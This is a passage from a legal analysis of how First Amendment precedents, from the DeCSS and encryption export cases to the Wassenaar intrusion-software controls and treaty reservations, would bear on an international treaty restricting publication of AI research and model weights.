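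The government also argued that the drug laws could not work if courts allowed exceptions. The Court accepted that a need for uniformity can be compelling, as with Social Security taxes, which the government could not collect effectively if people could opt out on religious grounds. But for 35 years the government had let Native Americans use peyote, which contains another banned hallucinogen, and it could not show that this had undermined enforcement. The peyote exception made it very hard to defend the position of a federal lawyer who had told the justices that the government could not allow even one drop of hoasca once a year.

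In an AI case, the government could produce much better evidence than it did in *O Centro*. It might show from the negotiating record that another country agreed to limit its research only because the United States would do the same. It might also present intelligence that the country would resume work if American papers were published. Courts would probably give some weight to the government's judgments about the other country, as the Supreme Court did for foreign-policy predictions in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010).

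The government would also have a stronger case for uniformity than it had with the tea, because one published algorithm could reach every laboratory in the world, while officials could watch 130 people drink hoasca and count the shipments. But exceptions in the AI law would weaken this argument. If Congress banned academic papers on a method but let companies share it with thousands of employees and contractors, challengers would compare that gap to the peyote exception.

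A treaty could also help the government by making a restriction more effective. If only the United States banned a line of research, challengers could argue that silencing American authors would achieve nothing because foreign scientists would publish the same results. That objection is weaker if the other main AI powers enforce the same ban. The government could then cite the treaty as evidence that the restriction would work, without claiming that a treaty promise has special constitutional weight.

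Relying on the treaty promise alone would be circular. If the government defined its compelling interest as complying with a treaty that requires a publication ban, no milder law could serve that interest, so the ban would automatically be narrowly tailored. The President and the Senate could then restrict almost any speech by first promising another country that they would, which is what *Reid* was meant to prevent. No court has decided this question for AI, but a judge following *Boos* and *O Centro* would probably consider the danger the treaty addresses, not just the promise, and ask whether something less than a ban could control that danger.

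### Reservations for free speech

The United States has anticipated conflicts between treaties and free speech before, and has often dealt with them by attaching reservations. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires countries to prohibit propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. American law protects much of this speech. When the United States joined the covenant in 1992, the first of its *Reservations and Declarations* provided that Article 20 "does not authorize or require legislation or other action" restricting speech and association that the Constitution protects.

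Two years later the United States joined the *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination*. Article 4 requires countries to punish the spread of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred, and to ban organizations that promote racial discrimination. In its reservation, the United States cited its "extensive protections of individual freedom of speech" and refused any obligation to restrict them. *Freedom of Speech, Expression and Association* explains that a United Nations committee had interpreted Article 20 of the earlier covenant broadly, and that the United States wanted to make clear that it could not accept duties inconsistent with its own protections. Several other countries also qualified their acceptance of Article 4.

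The reservation to the Genocide Convention is broader. Countries that join the convention must punish direct and public incitement to commit genocide. When the United States ratified it in 1988, it declared that nothing in the convention required or authorized action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States." Ireland, Norway and several other European governments objected, partly because a country is not supposed to use its domestic law to escape a treaty. They also could not tell from such general wording which duties the United States had accepted.

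Congress still made incitement to genocide a crime, but it defined incitement narrowly, as urging others to act imminently in circumstances where they are substantially likely to do so. This closely follows the Supreme Court's test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) for when the government may punish advocacy of illegal conduct. In effect, Congress carried out as much of the treaty's speech provision as the First Amendment clearly allowed, and the reservation excused the United States from the rest.

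Under *Reid*, Americans would keep their free-speech rights in domestic courts even without these reservations. The reservations keep the United States from breaking its promises to other countries when those courts enforce the rights.

### Breach abroad after a defeat in court

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is separate from the convention on diplomats, bars a country from using its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The United States has never ratified this convention, but it accepts many of its rules as customary international law, which binds countries without a treaty. The United States could therefore be in breach of an AI treaty if a court struck down the statute implementing it. Other governments could treat the court's decision as an act of the United States, since courts are part of the state.

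The *Medellín* case had a similar ending. In July 2008, after the Supreme Court ruled for Texas, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to take all measures necessary to prevent the execution of José Medellín and four other Mexican prisoners while it considered a further request from Mexico. Texas executed Medellín the next month. In January 2009 the international court found that the United States had breached the order, even though the President had no way under American law to make Texas comply.

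Article 46 contains a narrow exception that lets a country challenge the validity of its own consent if giving it violated a fundamentally important domestic rule about the power to make treaties. The violation must be obvious to any other country acting normally and in good faith. Nigeria invoked this exception in a border dispute with Cameroon, arguing that its head of state had signed a 1975 declaration without the approval that Nigerian law required. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2002, saying that countries have no general duty to keep track of legal and constitutional developments in other countries.

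The exception would be even less likely to help the United States with an AI treaty. It concerns the power to make treaties, so it most naturally applies when, for example, a President skips a required Senate vote. American lawyers could argue that nobody has the power to promise what the First Amendment forbids. But they would still have to show that the violation was obvious when the United States joined, which is hard while American courts have yet to decide how the First Amendment applies to AI. China could reasonably reply that its diplomats could not have recognized a violation that American lawyers were unsure about.

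A breach could put the whole agreement at risk. Under Article 60 of the same convention, if one party to a two-country treaty violates a provision essential to its purpose, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with more members, if one country's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own performance. The classic example is a disarmament treaty, because a country that keeps its promise may be in danger after a rival breaks the same one. An AI treaty would probably fall into this category.

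### What a reservation would do to an AI treaty

A free-speech reservation would protect the United States from that kind of breach, but it would weaken an AI treaty more than it weakens the human-rights treaties. If Americans remain free to publish racist pamphlets, France can still enforce its own laws against them. A published training method, however, makes every country's cap on computation less effective. Many of the leading AI laboratories are American, so if the United States exempted publication, much of the research the treaty was supposed to slow could continue to spread.

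Under the general rules, reservations are also reciprocal, so to the extent that the United States excludes a duty, the other parties do not owe that duty to the United States. This has little practical effect in a human-rights treaty, because no government wants to mistreat its own citizens just because the United States made a reservation. In an AI treaty, China could claim the same freedom to let its researchers publish. But it might prefer to keep its research secret and read the American papers, which could give it an advantage over the United States and would still undermine the treaty.

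The other countries might not allow a reservation. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its main articles. Even without such a clause, a reservation needs every party's acceptance if only a few countries negotiated the treaty and each joined on the condition that all the others apply it in full. In a treaty between two countries, a reservation is effectively a new offer.

The drafters could instead write the constitutional limit into the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country facing a surprise inspection must give inspectors the greatest possible access while taking account of its constitutional rules on searches and property. The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking requires countries to criminalize public incitement to drug offences, but makes this duty subject to their constitutional principles. An AI treaty could include a similar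 clause for its limits on private publication, while keeping its duties on training runs, chips and government-funded research unconditional. The parties would know about the gap before signing and could tighten the other limits to compensate.

They would still not know its exact size. US federal courts do not give advisory opinions, so the Senate could not ask them to review the treaty before ratification, as French leaders can ask their Constitutional Council to do. The first ruling would probably come only after Congress had passed the implementing statute. The other parties might therefore want a clause providing for renegotiation or withdrawal if an American court blocked part of the law.

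## Two international commitments that restricted software: the copyright treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States has twice limited the distribution of computer code after making an international commitment. Its limit on programs that break copy protection, which followed the copyright treaty, has survived repeated First Amendment challenges. Its limit on hacking tools and the knowledge behind them, which followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, drew so many objections that the government renegotiated the commitment before applying it at home.

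### A treaty about digital locks

In December 1996 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty in Geneva on copyright in the internet age. Article 11 of the treaty (WIPO, 1996) requires countries to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against people who get around the technical locks on copyrighted works. Article 11 does not mention software for breaking those locks. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations (1998), in *WIPO Copyright Treaty (WCT) (1996) and WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty (WPPT)*, interpreted this duty to include protection against lock-breaking devices, but noted that Article 11 left the details to national law.

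The copyright treaty forbids reservations, so the United States could not have opted out of a duty that threatened free speech. According to the Congressional Record's *Resolution of Ratification of the Treaties* (1998), the Senate's one reservation concerned a companion treaty on performances and sound recordings. But each country promises to carry out the copyright treaty "in accordance with" its own legal system, which gave Congress some discretion in how to implement it.

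Congress used that room to write the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. In *Statement on Congressional Action on Digital Millennium Copyright Legislation*, Clinton (1998) welcomed the act as the law that would implement both treaties. The act forbids people to break a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids them to make or distribute technology that is designed or marketed mainly for breaking such locks, or that has little other commercial use. Offenders can face lawsuits and criminal penalties. The act has exemptions for encryption research and security testing, among other things, and every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt further kinds of lock-breaking. The Librarian cannot grant exemptions from the ban on distributing tools, which is the part of the act that most directly limits what programmers may publish.

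### The magazine that published a DVD-copying program

Film studios scrambled the movies on their DVDs with an encryption system called CSS and gave the keys only to manufacturers who promised to keep them secret. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. Johansen was apparently trying to build a DVD player for Linux, an operating system that had none. Their program, DeCSS, unscrambled a disc and saved the movie as an ordinary file that anyone could copy.

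Two months later Eric Corley, who published the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, wrote an article for its website about how the group had cracked CSS. He included the program's source and object code at the end. Corley testified that his readers expected to see the evidence, and that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Hundreds of other websites also posted the program.

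Eight studios sued in January 2000. Corley obeyed a judge's order to take the program down but kept his links to other sites that had it, as an act of "electronic civil disobedience." After a trial, Judge Lewis Kaplan permanently barred him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it to spread it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld that order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001).

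The appeals court agreed with Corley that code can be speech. It reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that most people can't read musical scores either. Programmers explain ideas to one another in code, so a rule that protected only descriptions of code would hamper them. The court included object code because experienced programmers can read it and often do.

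Mark and Scher's comparison of model weights to object code helps the government less than it seems to, because the court in *Corley* considered it irrelevant how hard a work is to read. The government has a better argument based on a footnote in the opinion. The law professor Orin Kerr had objected that handing someone a padlock also conveys how padlocks work, yet nobody calls a padlock speech. The Second Circuit answered that code, unlike a padlock, uses a notation that people understand. The government could argue that weights are more like the padlock, because a researcher can learn things by studying them but nobody wrote them as a message.

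### Why the ban was content-neutral

The court held that the statute was content-neutral, rejecting Corley's argument that it singled out scientific expression on one topic, how to defeat CSS. It reasoned that someone must read, understand and act on a recipe or blueprint before it produces anything, while a person can run a program with one click without understanding it. The court therefore treated code as having an expressive part, which informs programmers, and a functional part, which instructs a machine. It found that the law applied to DeCSS "solely because of its capacity to instruct a computer" to unscramble DVDs. Likewise, a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

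Computer scientists supporting Corley replied that a program on a website is as passive as a cake recipe, and that any harm comes from whoever runs it. Judge Kaplan had partly agreed, accepting that a program's function was a stand-in for the harm it was likely to cause. But he thought the link between publication and harm was unusually close for a program like DeCSS, because someone would certainly use it and every recipient could pass on perfect copies. The appeals court quoted this passage at length and adopted it.

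The same reasoning would help a government that wanted to stop an open-weight release, because model weights also spread in perfect copies. It would help less if most people used the model lawfully, whereas DeCSS had essentially one function, which Congress had already made illegal.

Because the court had classified the ban as content-neutral, it applied intermediate scrutiny. It found that the government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorized access to copyrighted works, and that this interest was unrelated to suppressing ideas. The harder question was whether the ban burdened much more speech than necessary. Congress could have punished only the people who broke into copyrighted works, and not Corley. The court acknowledged that alternative but said that a content-neutral law need not use the least restrictive method. Corley had not suggested any way to publish the expressive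 part of the code without giving everyone a working tool.

The studios did not need strong proof of harm. Much of their evidence that DeCSS had increased piracy was indirect, such as a sharp rise in advertisements for pirated DVDs after the program appeared. The program was already widely available, but that did not help Corley.

### Links, prose and copies already in circulation

Judge Kaplan found the links a closer call than the program. If website owners were liable whenever a linked page turned out to contain DeCSS, many would stop linking. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence of three things:

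- the person responsible for the link knew that the program was on the other site;
- the person knew that nobody could lawfully offer it;
- the person created or kept the link in order to spread it.

The appeals court upheld the order against Corley's links without deciding whether the Constitution required a test that strict. It rejected his argument that the studios also had to prove an intent to cause harm. Corley had compared his links to a newspaper that prints the address of a shop selling obscene books. The court thought the comparison failed because the police can close the shop before it sells many books, while a link gives everyone instant access.

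In a parallel California case, the organization that licensed CSS sued Andrew Bunner, who had also posted DeCSS, under the state's trade-secret law. In 2003 the California Supreme Court agreed with the New York judges that an order against posting the program was content-neutral. But the following year a lower California court lifted the preliminary order against Bunner because so many people already had the program that it was probably no longer a secret, and stopping him from posting it burdened more speech than necessary. The California and New York results are compatible because trade-secret law requires secrecy and the 1998 act does not. Still, someone accused of reposting model weights that had been online for months would have good reason to cite the California decision.

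The order against Corley covered the program and the links, but not his prose account of how the group had cracked CSS. The court's distinction between code and prose depends on how much human work it takes to turn an explanation into a working tool. The Second Circuit recognized in 2001 that this amount might change. It cited early programs that could translate English descriptions into source code, and predicted that computers would increasingly be able to carry out instructions written for people. It treated this as a reason to protect code, since English instructions are clearly protected.

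Current AI models can often write a working program from a description in a research paper. A government could use Judge Kaplan's argument about harm to claim that such a paper is now almost as functional as code. That would reverse the court's prediction and let officials treat much technical writing as a functional tool. A court following *Corley* would more likely keep protecting the paper.

### Green and Huang challenge the statute

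In 2016 two researchers challenged the same act in Washington. Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins computer scientist who looks for security flaws, wanted to sell a textbook containing code that could bypass security measures. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an inventor, wanted to sell a device called NeTVCR and publish its code. The device would defeat the technology that stops people from recording high-definition video. Huang said buyers could use it for new kinds of expression, such as showing a live presidential debate beside a commentator's blog.

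When the case first reached the federal appeals court in Washington, a unanimous panel refused to block enforcement against the two men while the case continued (Judge Tatel, 2022, *Green v. United States Department of Justice*). The Librarian of Congress had exempted Green's research in 2018, and a government lawyer told the judges that Green could lawfully publish the book even if a reader could assemble a working tool from it. Green therefore faced no credible threat of prosecution and had no standing to ask for the order. The government's concession shows that a law about tools can still allow teaching, but it does not bind officials enforcing a different statute.

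Huang did face a real threat of prosecution. The government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive, so the parties disputed only the level of scrutiny. Tatel relied on *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), in which the Supreme Court treated as content-neutral a rule that distinguished signs advertising something on the same site from signs advertising something elsewhere. An inspector had to read a sign to apply the rule, but only to learn where the advertised business was. Similarly, an official has to read Huang's code to learn what it does, but any ideas it conveys are irrelevant.

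Under *City of Austin*, a ban on research papers is not content-based merely because someone has to read a paper to apply it. The government can therefore answer part of the argument from *Boos v. Barry*, the case about signs outside embassies. The rest still holds, because any harm from a paper, unlike the harm from Huang's code, would come from what its readers learn.

The act then easily passed intermediate scrutiny. The government had evidence that Huang's device would let people record almost anything shown on a modern screen and put it online. Huang had spent most of his brief arguing for strict scrutiny and offered no substantial rebuttal to that evidence.

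### The attack on the whole statute

The two men then dropped their individual claims and asked the court to strike down the act's bans for everyone. In *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), Judge Pillard again wrote for a unanimous panel that ruled against them.

Their first argument was overbreadth, which allows a court to invalidate a whole law if it restricts too much protected speech relative to its lawful uses. They said filmmakers and teachers need to break digital locks to make lawful use of film clips. Pillard replied that many of the act's applications had nothing to do with speech. It applies to someone who breaks the lock on a smart alarm clock to repair it, and its main target is piracy. A teacher who could not copy a clip could still play the scene from the DVD in class.

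The second argument was that the Librarian's exemptions amounted to a licensing system for speech, and therefore a prior restraint. The court compared the act to a law against trespassing, which sometimes stops a protester but also applies to birdwatchers and drug dealers. It contrasted the act with a city ordinance that required the mayor's permission to put newspaper racks on the pavement. The ordinance gave the mayor an obvious opportunity for censorship because every newspaper rack distributes speech, while breaking a digital lock has no such regular connection with speech.

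The decision would help a government defend a licence for large training runs more than a licence for publishing models. The Librarian announces in advance that whole categories of people may break certain digital locks, whereas an agency that licensed open-weight releases would decide whether a particular developer could publish a particular file. If the file is speech, the agency's power would be much closer to the mayor's power over newspaper racks. Pillard also left room for future challenges by individuals, including anyone who could show that the Librarian had granted or refused an exemption because of what people wanted to say.

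### How much the treaty mattered in court

Neither appeals court gave the copyright treaty any weight in its First Amendment analysis. The Second Circuit quoted Article 11 to explain where the statute came from, and noted that Congress had been working on the problem before the treaty. Tatel did not mention the treaty. Pillard wrote in passing that Congress had been "obligated to implement" the two WIPO agreements. That overstated the obligation, because the Senate had not yet consented to them when Congress passed the act. The copyright treaty entered into force in March 2002, more than three months after *Corley*.

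The government did not need the treaty to justify the law, because preventing piracy was a substantial interest by itself. That result is consistent with *Boos* and *O Centro*, the hoasca tea case, in which the Supreme Court did not treat an international promise as sufficient by itself. But it does not show how a court would rule if the domestic reason for a law were weaker.

*Golan v. Holder* (2012) came closer to that situation. To comply with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, Congress had restored copyright in many foreign works that Americans had been using freely. The conductor Lawrence Golan and others who had relied on those works sued. The Supreme Court upheld the law and spoke approvingly of Congress's wish to comply fully with the convention. Its free-speech ruling, however, relied on protections already built into copyright law, such as fair use and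 the freedom to repeat a work's ideas, and AI law has no equivalent tradition.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Each member is supposed to control exports of the listed items. The arrangement is not a treaty, and members carry out its decisions under their own laws and at their own discretion.

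In December 2013, after reports that repressive governments had used European spyware against dissidents, the Wassenaar members added entries on "intrusion software." They defined this as software that evades a computer's defences to take or change data, or to make the machine follow outside instructions. The entries covered products specially designed to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" required to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. In export law, "technology" means information, such as technical instructions and know-how.

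*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed how the United States would apply these entries. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers most export controls on dual-use goods. Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada, and nearly all the usual exceptions would be removed. Applicants would have to hand over relevant source code on request. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for products that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker.

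The proposal covered ordinary defensive work as well as spyware. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the controlled products included penetration-testing tools, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses, and that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities" of computers and how to exploit them. Three law firms warned their clients about the proposal. Pillsbury's *Strict Controls Proposed on the Export of Cybersecurity Items* said that companies would need licences for tools they legitimately use to test themselves. Steptoe's *Proposed Cybersecurity Export Rule* called the burden potentially prohibitive, and ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* listed the narrower exceptions and extra paperwork.

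Security researchers objected that they have to exchange details of flaws across borders, often within hours. Google said in July 2015 that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because the rule could apply to emails, bug reports and some conversations between its employees. That autumn HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because it was difficult to comply with Japan's version of the controls.

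Some of the objections concerned free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group whose lawyers had helped represent Corley, was among the critics who warned about requiring a government licence to share security research. Judges had already considered similar licences for encryption code in *Bernstein* and *Junger*. The published-information exemption would have kept public articles and talks outside the rule, so a researcher could have posted a dangerous flaw publicly without a licence, yet might have needed one to warn a foreign software company privately.

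A court would probably have treated the two parts of the proposal differently. The government could have defended its controls on finished tools with the reasoning in *Corley*, since those controls depended on what the tools did. That reasoning does not cover the controls on technology, which applied to explanations that one person gives another.

### The 2017 text and the 2021 rule

In March 2016 the Commerce Department announced that it would ask the other Wassenaar members to remove the control on technology. The first round of talks failed. In December 2017 the members kept the control but exempted vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them) and the sharing of information needed to respond to a cyberattack. They also narrowed the entries on tools, so that "command and control" replaced the broad references to operating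 and communicating with intrusion software.

The United States published a new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule adopted the 2017 exemptions and added an exception that let companies send most of the listed items to most countries without a licence. Many exports to government users in countries such as China and Russia still required a licence. No court has ruled on whether the 2015 proposal or the 2021 rule complies with the First Amendment. The government probably changed its position more because of the practical burden on American companies than because of the constitutional argument.

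### What the two histories suggest for an AI treaty

The government could rely on the copyright cases to defend the parts of an AI agreement that restrict working software, although model weights raise questions that DeCSS did not. The parts that restrict know-how are more like the Wassenaar entry on technology. MIRI's draft treaty would go further than that entry by restricting publication as well as private exchange. A clause modelled on the 2017 exemptions might allow researchers to share a dangerous discovery with people working on defences against it, but it would not protect a scientist who just wanted to publish.

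Each commitment's wording also affected how easily the United States could protect researchers. Article 11 described a result in general terms, so Congress could include exemptions for encryption research and security testing from the start. The Wassenaar entries described the controlled items in detail, and export officials had agreed on that wording before most security researchers knew about it. Changing it required every member's consent and took four years.

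Researchers had a chance to object only because the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments. The bureau said the law did not require it to ask, because the rule involved military and foreign affairs. An agency carrying out an AI treaty could claim the same exemption and issue a final rule immediately.

The United States could also delay applying the 2013 controls without violating any treaty. European Union countries began applying them at the end of 2014, while the American government took until 2022. Under a binding AI agreement, a delay that long could be a breach.

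## Encryption export controls: Bernstein, Karn and Junger

Export licences for technical knowledge, and doubts about whether the First Amendment allows them, predate the Wassenaar dispute. The licences originally covered weapons designs, but by the 1990s officials were also applying them to encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Three men sued for the right to distribute code. Their suits are the closest precedents for a licence on AI source code, because the government required advance permission, on national-security grounds, for text that programmers could read and computers could run.

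### Helping a foreign company build weapons

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) require a licence to export listed weapons or "technical data" about them. In the 1970s Edler Industries, an American aerospace firm, agreed to give a French company technical help with a tape-wrapping program. The department refused a licence, but the firm sent the information anyway. A trial court convicted the firm and Vernon Edler. According to Leagle, a database of court decisions, the court fined the firm $25,000 and gave Edler a suspended two-year sentence on condition that he spend ten weekends in custody.

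The defendants argued that the information was speech and that the government could not require a licence for it. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, partly agreed. To avoid serious interference with scientific exchange, it read the rules to cover only data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the weapons list. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the military use. The court ordered a new trial under this narrower reading. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) explains that a law limited in this way controls the conduct of helping foreign companies obtain arms and does not restrain protected speech.

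Most AI research has peaceful uses, so a licence modelled on *Edler* would depend on what the sender knew about the recipient. That could work for a contract with a foreign laboratory, but it would work poorly for code posted on a public website, which has no particular recipient.

### The government's own lawyers

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sent an opinion to Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, about cryptography research that scientists did without government support or supervision. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the office concluded that the State Department's licensing scheme was unconstitutional because it imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas without meaningful safeguards.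 The office thought the department might fix this with more precise standards and a procedure requiring the government to go promptly to court whenever it refused a licence.

The State Department redrafted its rules without adding that procedure. Theodore Olson, who then headed the office, reviewed the draft in July 1981 and sorted exporters by their connection to the people who might use the data abroad:

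- An exporter who agrees to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use the technology can be made to get a licence. Olson compared this to giving information to a partner in a bank robbery.
- An exporter who uses technical data to promote a sale can probably be made to get one too, because commercial advertising has weaker protection.
- A speaker with no connection to any foreign enterprise generally cannot, even if the speaker has reason to know that someone may take the data abroad and use it to make weapons.

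Olson's examples of that last kind of speaker were a university lecturer, and an engineer who discusses theory at home with foreign friends. Requiring them to get a licence would be presumptively unconstitutional unless there was something like a grave and immediate threat to national security. A reasonable fear that a listener might later do something dangerous would not be enough.

Later that month the Justice Department office reviewed the Commerce Department's rules on civilian technology with military uses. It concluded that, under the test from the Pentagon Papers case, a licensing system would probably survive only if it were limited to exports likely to cause grave harm. But it also advised that rules could cover "a far broader range of conduct" if they punished people afterwards instead of requiring a licence. For AI, this would leave Congress more room to penalize harmful disclosures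 than to make every researcher get permission first.

These opinions do not bind judges, but they are awkward for the government because its own lawyers had concluded, long before the encryption suits, that much of the licensing system was probably invalid.

### The published-information exemption

The 1980 draft of the arms rules let exporters send published data without a licence. Material counted as published if people could get it at places such as newsstands, bookstores or public libraries. By 1984 the State Department had instead excluded information in the "public domain" from technical data, so the licensing rules did not apply to it. The department said its revisions were meant to reflect First Amendment concerns.

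In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), Larry Simms, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, thought that moving the provision in the new draft made no substantive difference and that Olson's lecturer still had a problem. A university could now share unpublished technical data with most of its full-time foreign employees, but a researcher would need approval before disclosing the same data to a foreign student, a part-time colleague or a visitor at a seminar.

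Both the State Department's arms rules and the Commerce Department's rules on civilian technology still exclude published information. Under the Commerce rules, software generally counts as published once its author releases it to the public without restrictions, such as on an open website. This exemption removes much of the conflict that worried the Justice Department, because ordinary books and journals don't need a license. It gives less protection to private conversations about unpublished work, although the Commerce rules separately exempt much fundamental research.

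It is unclear whether the Constitution requires the exemption. Simms wrote that once information was in the public domain, "we cannot conceive of circumstances" in which the government could restrict its export. The Ninth Circuit took a different view in *United States v. Posey* (1989), where a dealer in technical data about military and commercial aircraft argued that the First Amendment protected the export of data available inside the United States. The court disagreed, reasoning that information can be relatively harmless at home and dangerous abroad, and that accepting the argument might force the government to clear public libraries of anything it wanted to keep from foreign armies.

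The Ninth Circuit considered the arms export rules again after federal agents stopped a couple boarding a flight from Los Angeles to Hong Kong in October 2005. Their luggage contained a CD with three encrypted files that the man's brother, Chi Mak, had given him. Chi Mak worked for a company that designed electrical systems for Navy ships. The court noted that the files included documents about making submarines and warships quieter.

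A jury convicted Mak of attempting to export a defence article to China and of conspiring to violate export control laws. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction and rejected Mak's First Amendment argument, holding, in the language of intermediate scrutiny, that the arms export law was substantially related to an important government interest. The trial judge had told the jury that the government must prove the documents were not in the public domain. The case therefore supports controls on secret transfers of unpublished military technology, but it is little help in deciding whether the government can require a licence to publish.

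The State Department's public-domain exemption for published information did not cover encryption software, because the department treated that software as a defence article rather than technical data. When the Commerce Department took over export controls on civilian encryption at the end of 1996, it also excluded encryption software from its own exemption for published software. A programmer therefore needed a licence to post encryption code online, but could post most other software without one.

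### Karn's book and disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included source code for several encryption methods. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its authority. Karn then asked about a computer disk containing the same code. The department classified the disk as a defence article and rejected two appeals, so Karn sued.

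Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). The arms export statute barred courts from reviewing the department's decision to classify an item as a weapon, but both sides agreed that Karn could still bring constitutional claims. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the source code and its explanatory comments, though he remarked in a footnote that source code is "merely a means of commanding a computer."

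Karn argued that the disk was pure speech and that strict scrutiny should apply. Richey replied that the government's reason for a rule matters more than the form of the expression. Officials worried that foreign intelligence targets would use encryption to hide their communications, and had no objection to any idea in the code. Richey therefore treated the rule as content-neutral and applied the *O'Brien* test. He also rejected a comparison with *Minneapolis Star*, the newspaper-ink case, because the export rules did not single out publications for a special tax.

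Karn's best practical argument was that the restriction achieved nothing. Foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, and Karn said that some of it was weak enough for the National Security Agency to break. Richey called this a disagreement with the President's foreign-policy judgment and refused to examine it. He found it rational to treat the disk differently from the book because typing or scanning the printed code took more time and effort. Even with the disk, a user still had to add some instructions and convert the program into object code.

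Richey's deference is the weakest part of the decision as a guide to AI. Under the *O'Brien* test, a restriction must further an important interest, and it is hard to judge that without considering whether the restriction does any good. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after Commerce had taken over encryption licensing, without ruling on the First Amendment claim.

### Bernstein and Snuffle

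Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to make a political argument. The arms export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a fixed-length output from which the input is very hard to recover. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and he used Snuffle to show that a hash function could serve as the core of an encryption system.

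Bernstein described Snuffle in an academic paper, in source code written in C, and in English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. The State Department told him that exporting any of the three required a licence. In June 1995, after Bernstein had sued, it dropped its claim over the paper but not over the code or the instructions.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code was speech. Ross explains in a law review comment, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, that Patel treated code as a language and compared it with recipes and music. That December, Patel held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996) that the State Department's licensing of encryption speech was an unlawful prior restraint. Authority over civilian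 encryption then moved to the Commerce Department, and Bernstein challenged the new rules. In August 1997 Patel struck those down too, partly because they treated encryption less favourably than other software.

The government appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion first considered whether source code is expressive. She reasoned that programmers write it for people to read and that a computer cannot run it directly. Cryptographers use it to state a method precisely, as economists use graphs and mathematicians use equations. The Snuffle code, as submitted, filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything because it omitted the hash function.

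The government answered that code differs from a recipe or manual because it can control a machine without conveying any information to the user. Fletcher thought this argument would also let officials license ordinary speech for its "functional" effects, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands.

Officials decided each licence application by asking whether the export was consistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests," and the rules gave no more specific guidance. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who faced no deadline. Applicants could appeal within the department, which had to answer only "within a reasonable time," but they could not ask a court to review the final decision. Fletcher concluded that officials had boundless discretion and that the scheme lacked a short fixed deadline and prompt judicial review, two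 of the safeguards from the film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland*.

All three judges agreed that the government's purpose did not matter at this stage. A licensing rule that gives officials unlimited discretion can be a prior restraint even if the government has a neutral reason for it, so the panel did not decide whether the encryption rules were content-based. The Supreme Court later relaxed part of this approach for content-neutral permits in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, a case about park rallies. But the Court still requires standards and court review that the encryption rules lacked.

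Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech. Most people want such code to protect their messages, he wrote, and have no interest in discussing it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as applied to him, but not ask the court to strike them down for everyone. The third judge, Myron Bright, joined Fletcher but saw some merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

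### What the panel said about object code

In a footnote, Fletcher wrote that the panel expressed "no opinion" on whether object code was expressive enough to trigger the First Amendment rules against prior restraints. Snuffle did not involve object code, and the parties had given the court no evidence that cryptographers used it to communicate. She also wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive.

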